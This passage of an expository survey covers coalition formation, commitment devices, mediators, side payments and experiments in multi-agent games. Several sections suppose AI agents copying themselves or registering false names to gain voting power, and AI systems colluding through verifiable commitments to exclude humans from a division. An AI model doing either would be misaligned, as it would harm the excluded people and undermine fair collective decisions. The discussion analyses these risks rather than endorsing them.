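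Programs submitted in advance also make the alpha assumption useful. It seemed absurd for a cartel because the outsiders would have no reason to flood the market after a firm had left, but their programs can commit them to doing so. The assumption then describes what a deviating group should expect, provided that the outsiders can't withdraw their programs.

### Programs for any number of agents

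Cooper and colleagues state Tennenholtz's folk theorem for any number of players, but it covers only deviations by a single player. It therefore allows an equal split in the majority game, even though any pair could overturn that split.

Programs that simulate their opponents are less brittle than programs that compare texts. In the two-agent case, a simple version cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other agent's program and copies its action. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one of them cooperates immediately and the process stops.

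With three agents, each program must simulate two others. It starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the process may never stop. With ten agents, ε would have to be at least 8/9 for the process to be sure to stop, and the programs would then rarely respond to what the others do.

A program could simulate just one of the other programs, chosen at random, but that simulation might not show whom to punish. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, agents 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Agent 1 can transfer 3 from either of them to the other. If agents 2 and 3 both give, all three get 6. If agent 2 takes instead, it gets 11, and a transfer by agent 1 reduces this only to 8. To bring agent 2 below 6, agent 3 must also stop giving, which together with the transfer leaves agent 2 with 5. If agent 1's program simulates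 only agent 2 and the simulation shows it taking, agent 2 could be the original offender or could be punishing agent 3.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, a 2022 paper, remarks that none of the robust approaches it covers was enough to prove the folk theorem for games with any number of players. Cooper and colleagues later proved it for simulation-based programs by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many layers of simulation to run, and each simulated program receives a shortened version of it, so the simulation must eventually stop. The programs can then simulate everyone, respond to the whole history of simulated actions, and reach any feasible payoffs that give each agent strictly more than its threat point.

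Without the shared sequence, simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. But Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games where each agent's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each agent's action. Their example and the public-good game both have this form.

### Conditions on actions

With conditional strategies, which depend on the others' actions rather than on their programs, a disagreement gives everyone the worst payoff in the game. Bastianello and Ismail prove that for three agents, some equilibrium is always Pareto efficient. Their construction starts from an outcome that gives one agent its highest possible payoff. In the public-good game, two agents contribute in that outcome and the third gets 1.2, so Pareto efficiency doesn't prevent free riding.

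With four or more agents, every outcome can be an equilibrium. The agents can choose conditions so that no agent can produce another consistent outcome by changing its strategy alone, and any agent that deviates gets the worst payoff. Even an outcome where one of four agents contributes alone and gets −0.4 could be an equilibrium, although in the actual game that agent could guarantee itself at least 0 by not contributing. The result depends entirely on a penalty for disagreement, which someone would have to impose.

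Bastianello and Ismail therefore turn to strong equilibrium. They give a three-agent game that has no strong equilibrium even with conditional strategies, and prove that one exists if some outcome gives at least two agents their highest possible payoffs. The public-good game doesn't meet this condition, since only one agent at a time can get the highest payoff, 1.2. It still has a strong equilibrium, in which each agent contributes if and only if both of the others do. These strategies are consistent with either all or none of the agents contributing, and the agents get the first outcome because it is better for everyone.

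### Mediators and the size of coalitions

The agents could also rely on a mediator. In Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), a mediator is a reliable party that asks agents for the right to play on their behalf and then follows a published rule. It can't stop agents from playing for themselves instead. In the public-good game, a mediator could contribute for all three agents if they all sign up and for none otherwise, which is the same rule the unanimity program uses.

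Monderer and Tennenholtz show that, in a rich class of settings, mediators can reach outcomes that are stable against deviations by coalitions. They call such an outcome a strong mediated equilibrium, also the title of their 2009 article. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators that have different information about what the agents do, and find a natural class that can implement fair and efficient outcomes that no coalition can upset. However, their mediators act only for agents who give them the right to play, so in the majority game two agents can keep that right and vote for their own division.

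Protecting an agreement against small coalitions may be enough. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k agents can gain by deviating together. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) considers a limit on coalition size reasonable in many applications because large coalitions are hard to coordinate. If ten agents need six votes to divide a pie and all vote for an equal split, no group of five can gain by deviating, because five agents can block the split but can't pass another. This protection helps little with three agents, because any two are already a majority.

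Some mediators only pass on information and recommendations. Agents may be able to replace such a mediator by talking to one another, but this is harder when the equilibrium must resist coalitions. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating together. According to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), if there are at most 3k agents, some games have a k-resilient equilibrium that the agents can reach with a mediator but not by talk alone. Guaranteeing that talk can replace a mediator when pairs may deviate together would therefore take at least seven agents.

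### When everyone must confirm

Program equilibrium assumes that the agents submit their conditions once. In *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, Gavan (2025) lets them negotiate for as long as they like. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. If all of them repeat their proposals in the next round, the actions become binding. The agents aren't impatient, and they know one another's payoffs. They may propose only actions that they would agree to at some point in the negotiations, which rules out threats that nobody would ever confirm.

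Gavan shows that, for any number of agents, an outcome can be a negotiated agreement if there is a punishment for each agent that meets two conditions. The agent's own action in the punishment must be a best response to the others' actions, and the agent must not prefer that punishment to the agreement or to any other agent's punishment. An outcome therefore qualifies if it is at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising).

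In the public-good game, conditional commitments can result in everyone contributing, two agents contributing while another free rides, or nobody contributing. The last outcome can persist because contributing requires everyone's confirmation, so an agent gains nothing by proposing something better if it expects the others to keep proposing not to contribute. Gavan finds that letting the agents pay one another doesn't remove the inefficiency, because each can still refuse to pay.

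In an extension of the theory, Gavan lets any group change its negotiating strategies together. The three agents could then move jointly from no contributions to full contribution. But allowing joint deviations can leave a game with no equilibrium, and under Gavan's definitions it does so here.

The three agents would now abandon any agreement with fewer than two contributors, since full contribution is better for all of them. They therefore can't threaten to contribute nothing, because they may propose only what they would agree to. An agent that always refuses to contribute is then guaranteed at least 0.6, because at least one of the others will contribute. Of the remaining agreements, only full contribution gives everyone at least 0.6. But if full contribution is the only possible agreement, the others must always propose to contribute, and an agent that refuses gets 1.2.

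Unanimity programs avoid this difficulty because they can carry out a punishment that their owners would never agree to afterwards. Gavan's rule is more realistic if the agents can renegotiate.

### Committing to payments

Agents can promise to pay one another if certain outcomes occur, instead of making their actions conditional. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts from Jackson and Wilkie's warning that such promises can backfire. In the paper's version of Chicken, if only agent 1 swerves, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 2. If only agent 2 swerves, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 0. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10.

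Agent 1 can promise to pay 20 to agent 2 if agent 1 alone swerves. Swerving while agent 2 drives straight would then leave agent 1 with −19, which is worse than crashing. Agent 1 will therefore drive straight whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 has to swerve. Agent 1 gets 2 and never has to pay, but the agents' total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

Geffner and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much each agent can promise at a time. In each round, the agents publicly commit to small payments to one another, or to destroying small amounts of their own payoffs. They then vote on whether to continue, and a single objection ends the process. If anyone deviates from the plan, the others stop and everyone falls back on an equilibrium of the game as it then stands. Because each promise is small, no agent can destroy that fallback in one step.

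Conditional commitments can hold a group of any size together if the original game has a suitable Nash equilibrium. The agents can then divide the highest possible total in any way that gives each of them strictly more than they would get in that equilibrium.

In the public-good game, the fallback is that nobody contributes. Suppose that in each round, every agent promises to give up another 0.1 if it is the only one that doesn't contribute. After five rounds, an agent that alone withheld its contribution would gain 0.4 but lose the 0.5 it had promised, so full contribution has become an equilibrium. If an agent fails to make one of these promises, the others end the process and nobody contributes.

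The fallback equilibrium must be non-degenerate, which roughly means that a small change in payoffs moves it only slightly. Geffner and colleagues give an example where the fallback doesn't meet this condition. Two agents get 5 each in the fallback and could get 6 each by cooperating, but one of them can upset the fallback with an arbitrarily small promise. That agent then gets at least 9 and leaves the other with about 2.

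In Geffner and colleagues' construction, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of agents, and also grows as the limit on each promise shrinks. They acknowledge that the agents still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and suggest a default such as an equal split.

Their theorem covers only deviations by a single agent. Suppose agent 3 makes no promises in the public-good game but keeps voting to continue. Agents 1 and 2 are supposed to stop and accept 0, but they would rather continue and make promises to each other until both are willing to contribute. That would give each of them 0.2 and agent 3 a payoff of 1.2, so the threat to stop has the same weakness as the unanimity program.

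*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) gives a mediator the legal power to turn payments and recommended strategies into binding offers. This stops an agent from using payments to influence the others while departing from its own part of the plan. But an agent that doesn't know the others' payoffs can't predict what they will do if it withdraws, so it may not believe a threat about how they would respond. The equilibrium also covers only deviations by one agent at a time.

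### Finding the best commitment

An agent that can commit before everyone else may still find it hard to work out which commitment is best. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome. With one follower, the best commitment is easy to find. For each outcome, the leader calculates the smallest payment that would make the follower choose it, then picks the outcome that leaves the leader with the most after the payment.

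Finding the best commitment is NP-hard when two followers choose at the same time, even if the leader has only one action. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The difficulty comes from the followers' effects on each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld translate a known hard problem about networks into a three-agent game. The problem concerns a network whose links run between two sides, and the task is to find a group of a required size on each side, equal in number, with every point in one group linked to every point in the other. In the game, the followers choose points, and they have an equilibrium that is good for the leader only if such groups exist. Payments don't help the leader in this game, so the hard part is finding out what the followers might do. This is hard even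 though the model assumes that the followers will choose the equilibrium the leader likes best.

Changing the rules can make the problem easy again. If three agents commit to definite actions and payments one after another, the first can find its best commitment efficiently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the problem is NP-hard if the three can instead commit to random choices between actions. They leave the case of more than three agents open. If the leader can send each follower a private recommendation and pay it for complying, an efficient method exists for any number of agents.

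NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with the size of the game, and small cases can still be simple. In the public-good game, a leader who can commit only to its own action and to payments has to pay each of the other two players 0.4 to contribute. It gains 0.6 from each contribution, so it should pay both and contribute nothing itself. The leader ends up with 0.4 and each follower with 0.6, for a total of 1.6 instead of the 2.4 that unanimity programs can achieve.

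## What changes when the agents are AI systems?

The theory assumes a fixed set of agents who can all sign binding agreements, who know what every coalition is worth, and whose payoffs are the only ones that count. Software agents may be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. They can also copy themselves, and there may be too many of them for anyone to compare every possible coalition. Their agreements may also affect people who had no part in the negotiations.

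### Which commitments can an agent make?

Most of the theory lets either every group bind itself or none. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, draw finer distinctions. A commitment device compels an agent to do what it has committed to, either by changing its incentives, as a fine does, or by removing its other options, as when an invading army burns its boats. A device is unilateral if one agent can use it alone, and multilateral if several agents must consent. The commitment itself may be unconditional, or it may depend on what others do. Here is one example of each combination in the public-good game:

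| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | Agent 3 commits never to contribute | Agent 1 submits a program that contributes only if the others do |
| **Multilateral** | All three sign a contract to contribute | Agents 1 and 2 sign a contract to contribute if agent 3 does |

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because an agent often only has to take a step that is hard to reverse. Conditional commitments can achieve more, but they are harder for one agent to construct because the agent must bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. In the public-good game, unconditional commitments let agent 3 free ride, which a conditional commitment could have prevented. New technology could therefore reduce cooperation if it made unconditional commitments easier before it did the same for conditional ones.

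Several unilateral conditional commitments can add up to a multilateral one. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States. Most states give all their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins in that state. Under the compact, a state commits to give them to the winner of the national vote instead, but only once the member states together have at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes. A state that joins early risks nothing, because its commitment has no effect until then. After that, the members decide the election whatever the other states do.

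Dafoe and colleagues mention cryptographic protocols, trusted hardware and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) as ways AI systems might make such commitments. These could enforce complex conditions without a central authority. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two robots that can read each other's programs before each presses a button to cooperate or defect. Reading the program proves little unless they can also verify that it controls the button. AI systems also lack some signals that people evolved, such as visible anger.

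Some agents may be easier to verify than others, and this affects which coalitions can form. Suppose that in the surplus game at *a* = 0.8, agents 1 and 2 can verify each other's commitments but nobody can verify agent 3's. Agents 1 and 2 can then make a stable agreement to share 0.8, because neither would believe a better offer from agent 3. Agent 3 gets nothing, and the three agents together get 0.2 less than they could have.

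Clifton also worries about commitment races, in which each side hurries to commit before the other. In Chicken, both drivers want to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. Transparency could help, because a country that monitors its rival can notice a doomsday device under construction. It could also make the race worse, because a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger. One remedy in the agenda is to commit to a threat only if the other side rejects a split chosen by a bargaining rule. This fails if one agent uses Nash's rule and the other uses a different one.

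In 2020, Clifton noted that research on program games had mostly studied two players and a single round. Cooper and colleagues have since filled part of that gap, but their results cover only deviations by one agent at a time.

### How many agents are there?

A program can run on several computers at once, so the number of agents may itself be a choice. Suppose three agents divide a pie by majority vote, with one vote each. If agent 1 makes two copies of itself and the copies can vote, it controls three of the five votes and takes the whole pie. The others would want to copy themselves too, and the agent that could run the most copies would win.

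One solution is to base votes on something that copying doesn't create, such as money or computing power. But *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) shows that an agent may still gain power by dividing its existing votes between two identities. The paper measures an agent's power by its Shapley value, which is the probability that its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one when the agents arrive in random order.

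Suppose three agents have 2 votes each and a proposal needs 6 votes to pass. All three must agree, so each has a power of 1/3. If agent 3 splits into two identities with 1 vote each, all four identities must agree, and each has a power of 1/4. Agent 3 now has a total power of 1/2, although it still has only 2 of the 6 votes. If a rule pays agents in proportion to their power, agent 3 gains at the others' expense.

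The result depends on the number of votes required:

| Votes needed | Who must agree before the split | Agent 3's power before | Agent 3's total power after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All three | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | All three | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | Any two | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When 5 votes are needed, the other two agents have 4 votes between them and need only one of agent 3's identities, so each identity makes the other less necessary. Each identity is decisive only if it arrives third, after both other agents, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders.

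Before the split, the games with 5 and 6 votes have the same characteristic function (the list of what each coalition is worth), since nothing passes in either game without all three agents. Yet splitting helps agent 3 in one game and hurts it in the other. The characteristic function therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of splitting.

Aziz and colleagues prove that in a game with n agents, splitting in two can multiply an agent's power by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. Splitting can also reduce the agent's power to as little as 2/(n + 1) of what it was. With three agents, these limits are 3/2 and 1/2, which are the changes in the first two rows of the table.

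An agent can gain more power by splitting into more than two identities. If everyone's consent is required and votes are infinitely divisible, an agent with ten identities facing two others has 10/12 of the power. A smallest unit of voting weight limits this gain. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) considers several big players who can all split their votes into whole-number parts, and finds that their total power cannot exceed twice their share of the votes. It also conjectures that splitting can't reduce their total power too much.

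An agent may have trouble finding a profitable split, because Aziz and colleagues prove that determining whether one exists is NP-hard. But this is weak protection against such splits, since they also give efficient methods for cases where the weights are not too large.

### Can a payment rule prevent splitting?

In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (2005), Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues prove that no rule can meet three conditions at once: divide the whole worth among the agents, give equal shares to those who contribute equally to every coalition, and never reward an agent for using false names.

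The proof needs only one project, which is worth 1 and requires three skills. Agent 1 has one of the skills and agent 2 has the other two. Neither can complete the project alone, so the rule must pay them 1/2 each. If agent 2 instead registers under two names, with one skill each, the project appears to need three equally important agents. The rule must then pay 1/3 to each name, so agent 2 gets 2/3. The Shapley value has this problem, and so does Nash's bargaining solution when it treats the agents alike.

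Dividing the payoff among skills instead of names would give agent 2 a share of 2/3 however many names it used, but it can reward an agent for hiding a skill. Suppose a different project needs skill A and either skill B or skill C, and agent 2 has both B and C. The Shapley value, applied to skills, gives 2/3 to A and 1/6 to each of the others, so agent 2 gets 1/3. If agent 2 hides C, B appears to be as necessary as A, and agent 2 gets 1/2.

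Agents can also gain by posing as a single agent. Suppose A, B and C have different owners. The only division in the core gives everything to A's owner, because the other two compete to work with it. If the owners of B and C pose as one agent, A's owner has no other possible partner, and the Shapley value gives the pair 1/2 between them instead of 1/3.

Yokoo and colleagues propose the anonymity-proof core, which pays for skills according to a core division and never rewards an agent for hiding a skill. In this example, it gives everything to the owner of A, but in general it may be empty even if every possible set of skills has a non-empty core. A weaker version always exists, but it may give some groups a reason to leave. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) adapts the Shapley value to the same setting.

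All these models treat the identities as names for a single agent. Real copies that share a goal would also behave differently from separate agents, which solves the free-rider problem among the copies but makes it worse between them and everyone else. In the public-good game, suppose agents 1 and 2 are copies that care only about their combined payoff. Each contribution raises that payoff by 0.2, so both contribute without a contract. Agent 3 can then rely on them to contribute and take 1.2 for itself. The copies would also find it harder to threaten to stop, because they gain from contributing even if agent 3 does nothing.

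### Finding the best grouping

Even if we know how many agents there are, comparing all their possible groupings may take too long. A group of n agents can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, because each agent is either in or out and we exclude the empty set. The number of coalition structures grows much faster. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, count them by adding one agent at a time. A new agent can join any existing coalition or start its own, so if Z(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n agents into k coalitions,

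Z(n, k) = k × Z(n − 1, k) + Z(n − 1, k − 1).

Adding Z(n, k) over all k gives the total number of structures.

| Agents | Coalitions | Coalition structures | Structures to search for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 512 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 52 trillion | 524,288 |

In the surplus game, the agents don't need to search for the best way to divide into coalitions, because the grand coalition produces the most. Sandholm and colleagues study games where merging two coalitions may lower their total worth, for example because larger groups spend more on communication or face antitrust penalties. Finding the best division is then NP-complete. A computer can quickly compare all the ways to divide ten agents if it already knows what each coalition is worth. But working out what one coalition is worth may mean solving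 a hard planning problem, such as finding the best routes for a joint fleet of trucks.

One search method checks the grand coalition and then every way of splitting the n agents into two groups. These 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures include every possible coalition at least once. If no coalition has a negative worth, the best structure searched is worth at least 1/n as much as the best possible structure. The bound holds because the best possible structure contains at most n coalitions, and each of them appears in a structure already searched, so none can be worth more than the best structure searched.

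For ten agents, the search covers 0.44 percent of the structures and finds one worth at least a tenth of the maximum. That guarantee is weak, but checking one more structure, the one in which every agent is alone, raises it to a fifth. The agents who are alone in the best possible structure can then be worth no more, in total, than the best structure found. The other agents are in groups of at least two, so there can't be many groups. After that, the search works through structures with larger and larger coalitions, and the guarantee improves more slowly.

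No search of fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures can guarantee anything, because it would miss at least one coalition, which could be worth far more than all the others. The natural approach of starting with separate agents and merging them step by step reaches the grand coalition last, so it can't guarantee anything until the search is finished.

In *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, an earlier version of the article, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues also consider how self-interested agents could share the work. Each agent searches part of the list and reports the best structure it finds. A randomly chosen agent may then check another's part, and it collects a penalty if it finds a better structure than the one reported. If the penalty is large enough, each agent almost certainly searches honestly, and checks are rare.

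The protocol forbids agents from objecting to the chosen structure on the grounds that they could do better in another, and it assumes that they don't form coalitions outside the protocol. Agents that can sign private contracts have no reason to respect either restriction. The method also assumes that a coalition's worth doesn't depend on how the other agents are grouped. If it does, the method needs a worth for each coalition in each structure, which for ten agents means 562,595 numbers instead of 1,023.

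### How hard is it to test the core?

To check whether a division is in the core, we can compare each coalition's combined payoff with its worth. As Dowell (2010) explains in *Tackling the Computational Complexity of Understanding Coalition Formation in Multi-agent Systems*, this becomes less practical as the number of agents grows. The time required grows only moderately (polynomially) with the number of worths listed, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents require at most 1,023 comparisons, while 40 require about 1.1 trillion.

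Many games have a much shorter description. If a coalition's worth is the sum of a number for each pair of its members, then 40 agents need only 780 numbers. Dowell develops a concise way of describing certain games and identifies natural cases where answering questions about the core takes time polynomial in the number of agents. A short description doesn't guarantee a fast test, but sometimes it makes one obvious. In the ten-agent pie, where any six agents can take everything, a division is in the core only if the six lowest-paid agents have the whole pie. They never do, so the core is empty.

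In a more complicated game, a division outside the core might last because nobody has found the coalition that would gain by leaving. This would protect the agreement as a cost of leaving would. The protection might not last if one agent had much more computing power than the rest, since it could find that coalition and tell the other members. Whether this would happen in practice is an open question.

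### Who is left out?

When game theorists call an outcome efficient, they count only the payoffs of the agents in the game. The three-firm cartel is efficient for the firms, but this calculation leaves out their customers. The price in that example is 1 minus total output. If we read this as what the next buyer is willing to pay, we can also calculate the buyers' gain, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

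| | Price | Total profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Full cartel | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The cartel raises the firms' profits by 0.0625 and costs the buyers 0.156, two and a half times as much. Buyers are better off when the firms can't agree. For example, the price halves when the five-firm cartel breaks up into three groups.

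Dafoe and colleagues discuss this kind of harm under the heading of exclusion and collusion. Their examples include bidders colluding in an auction and criminals using online reputation systems to find reliable partners. They also cite work in economics and law arguing that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even if firms never communicate. These arguments establish that better cooperation can hurt outsiders, but not how often AI systems will hurt them by cooperating.

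Even so, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to be beneficial overall. One of their arguments is that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. In the cartel, however, the harm to outsiders is larger than the benefit to members. The argument is stronger if the buyers can cooperate too, because they could then pay the firms to produce more, and everyone could gain. But each buyer would prefer to let the others pay, so the buyers would face a public-good problem.

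Their second argument is that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as when both sides train at chess or both have nuclear weapons. This holds only if the improvements are roughly equal. They also argue from history that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, have been more effective than smaller, parasitic ones. But a structure can be effective without being good for those outside it, so this is weaker evidence about outsiders' welfare.

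Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether multilateral commitments, such as contracts, favour cooperation over coercion more than unilateral ones do. They may do so among the signatories, since each has to consent, but a contract can also affect people who never consented to it, as a cartel agreement affects the cartel's customers.

The same problem could arise between AI systems and people. Suppose six of the ten agents dividing the pie are AI systems that can verify one another's commitments, and the other four are humans who can't make commitments that the AI systems would trust. The six can sign an irrevocable agreement to take 1/6 each, and the humans have no credible way to break it up. It is a conjecture that AI systems will have commitment devices that humans lack, but if they do, the result follows from the rules of the vote.

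Requiring everyone's consent would protect the humans from exclusion, but it would also make false names more valuable. If all ten agents share the pie equally, the four humans get 4/10 of it. If each of the six AI systems registers under two names and every name gets an equal share, the humans get only 4/16.

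## What have experiments on coalition formation found?

Theories of coalition formation disagree about the surplus game when a pair is worth more than 2/3 of the total. Some predict that two agents will take everything a pair can earn and leave the third with nothing, while others predict that all three will join but share unequally. Experiments with people can test these predictions directly. Experiments with AI agents are newer, and most leave out part of the problem.

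### People in the surplus game

Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, let groups of three people share 300 points if all three agreed, or 260 if only two did. Anyone left alone got nothing. This is the surplus game with *a* of about 0.87, so the core is empty. A computer picked someone at random to propose a pair or a group of three and how to divide the points. If anyone refused, the next offer came from someone who had not yet proposed. An accepted offer was final. Twelve sets of nine people played 20 rounds, in new groups of three each round, producing 720 outcomes.

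| Prediction for patient players | Proposer | Partner | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Coalitional Nash solution (any order) | 130 | 130 | 40 |
| Offers, refuser proposes next | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Offers, either of the other two proposes next | 156 | 104 | 0 |
| Offers, anyone may propose next | 173 | 87 | 0 |

The fourth row is closest to the rule in the experiment. A partner who refuses has an even chance of becoming the proposer. Otherwise, the third person proposes and picks the refuser half the time. Refusing is therefore worth half a proposer's share plus a quarter of a partner's share, and 104 is the smallest offer that prevents it.

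Over 86 percent of the groups formed a pair, as models of bargaining by offers predict. But the pairs most often split their points equally, so partners usually got 130 even though self-interested players would have accepted 104. As people gained experience, the splits became more equal and agreements among all three became rarer. People seem to have applied a norm of equality within the pair but not to the person they left out.

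People also refused opening offers to all three more often (38 percent) than opening offers to a pair (22 percent). Proposers lost their turn when an offer was refused, which is also why proposers in Okada's model leave out the third agent.

In a second version, everyone got 100 more points whatever happened, so the person left out got 100 instead of 0. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs shouldn't change the bargaining, but the share of pairs rose from 78 to 95 percent. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still get something.

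Most pairs left 40 points unclaimed, although both partners could have gained by giving the third person a small share of those points. Funaki and colleagues explain this with a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set that includes a cost of three-person negotiation. A cost of 40 points would cancel the gain from including the third person. They proposed this theory to account for their results, so it still needs a test that varies the cost.

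### When a stable division exists

In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) let three people make, accept or reject offers at any time. A coalition formed once all its members had agreed. All three people were much more likely to form a coalition together in games with a core than in games without one, and when there was a core, they often chose a division in it.

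In one of the games, A, B and C can get 120 by all agreeing, while A and B can get 90 as a pair, A and C 70, and B and C 50. An equal split of the 120 gives A and B 80 between them, so they would rather leave and take 45 each. A split of 45 for A, 40 for B and 35 for C is still outside the core, because A and B get 85 between them and could get 90 as a pair. But if they left and split the 90 equally, A would gain nothing.

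Divisions like this belong to the equal division core, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1972. A division is in the equal division core if no coalition can make all its members better off by splitting its own worth equally. When bargaining weights are equal, Vohra and Ray's coalitional Nash solution also limits a coalition's threats to equal splits of its worth. This limit describes people fairly well, though it looked strange for self-interested agents who can sign any contract. Most agreements outside the core were still in the equal division core.

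Most of the exceptions occurred because people ignored what B and C, the weakest pair, could do together. For example, if A gets 80 and B and C get 20 each, B and C can leave and take 25 each. So even with only three pairs to check, a division can last because the players who would gain by leaving together don't do so.

Details that the list of worths leaves out can also affect who joins a coalition. In Tremewan (2010), *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, participants were first grouped by their taste in paintings, and then divided money by majority vote in threes. In theory, any two of the three could form a coalition. When two came from one group and one from the other, the person in the minority earned significantly less, mainly because the other two more often split the money between themselves.

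An older experiment, *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, gave one player a monopoly over two weaker ones. It compared six combinations of what the players knew and whether they could talk. The monopolist's payoff depended largely on communication, even though the worth of every coalition stayed the same.

### Agents that learn to commit

Researchers have also built commitment devices for programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward. In work on alliances in many-player games, Hughes and colleagues (2020) let agents bind themselves if they all proposed the same plan for the whole group. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, made agreement easier. Each agent proposes only its own action, sees the other proposals, and accepts or rejects the combined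 plan. The plan binds everyone if all the agents accept it; otherwise each agent acts as it likes.

The training method lets each agent take into account how its proposal will affect whether the others accept. One version also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement. In a two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned to cooperate, while agents that learned independently ended up defecting. Agents that could offer each other payments also ended up defecting, apparently because they failed to find a contract that both would accept.

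Zhu and colleagues tested only one game with more than two agents, a public-good game. A contribution of 1 produces 1.5, which all the agents share equally. (The paper's formula omits the division by the number of agents, but without it an agent would gain nothing by free riding.) They ran the game with up to ten agents and report that agents accepted over 99 percent of the plans and achieved high total payoffs.

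The payoffs are less impressive when we compare them with full contribution. Each contribution raises the group's total by 0.5, so we can calculate the total for any number of contributors:

| Agents | Average total payoff | Total if all contribute | Fewest contributors who each gain | Total with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
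| 10 | 3.659 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |

The five agents achieved 80 percent of the possible total and the ten agents achieved 73 percent. In every case, the agents got close to what they would get if just enough of them contributed to make contributing worthwhile. With five agents, for example, four contributors get 0.2 each and a free rider gets 1.2. We can't tell from the averages who contributed, but they are consistent with agreements that let some agents free ride.

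The commitment rule permits free riding because it requires only that everyone accept the plan, whatever the plan contains. An agent can therefore propose a plan in which it contributes nothing. A unanimity program would rule out such a plan, but the penalty during training doesn't, because the plan is still better for everyone than no agreement.

The three-agent run avoided free-riding only because of its payoffs. Two contributors would have got nothing for their effort, so a third agent couldn't rely on them to go ahead without it. So unlike the earlier public-good game, this run didn't test whether agents can resist the temptation to free-ride. Two agents also couldn't sign a separate agreement after the third refused, because a single refusal cancelled the plan for everyone.

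### Agreements without enforcement

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then choose their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Kramár and colleagues (2022) built Diplomacy agents that negotiated in pairs using Nash's bargaining solution. In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect agreements between human players from their conversations in 140 online games.

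One method for detecting agreements between Diplomacy players uses the language model GPT-4o to list the places that two players discussed. A second model, from Meta's Diplomacy-playing system CICERO, predicts each unit's move before and after the conversation. If the prediction changes in a way that suggests an agreement, the method records one. In a test on conversations labelled by hand, it found 48 percent of the agreements, and 63 percent of those it recorded were real. GPT-4o alone found about as many, but only 26 percent of those it recorded were real.

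In the remaining games, the method found 11,008 agreements and counted 8,344 of them, or 76 percent, as kept. If it was as accurate here as in the test, more than a third of these agreements never existed, and a falsely detected agreement still counts as kept if the player happens to make the move. Players may also have promised moves they were going to make anyway. For both reasons, the 76 percent rate does not show that promises usually hold without enforcement.

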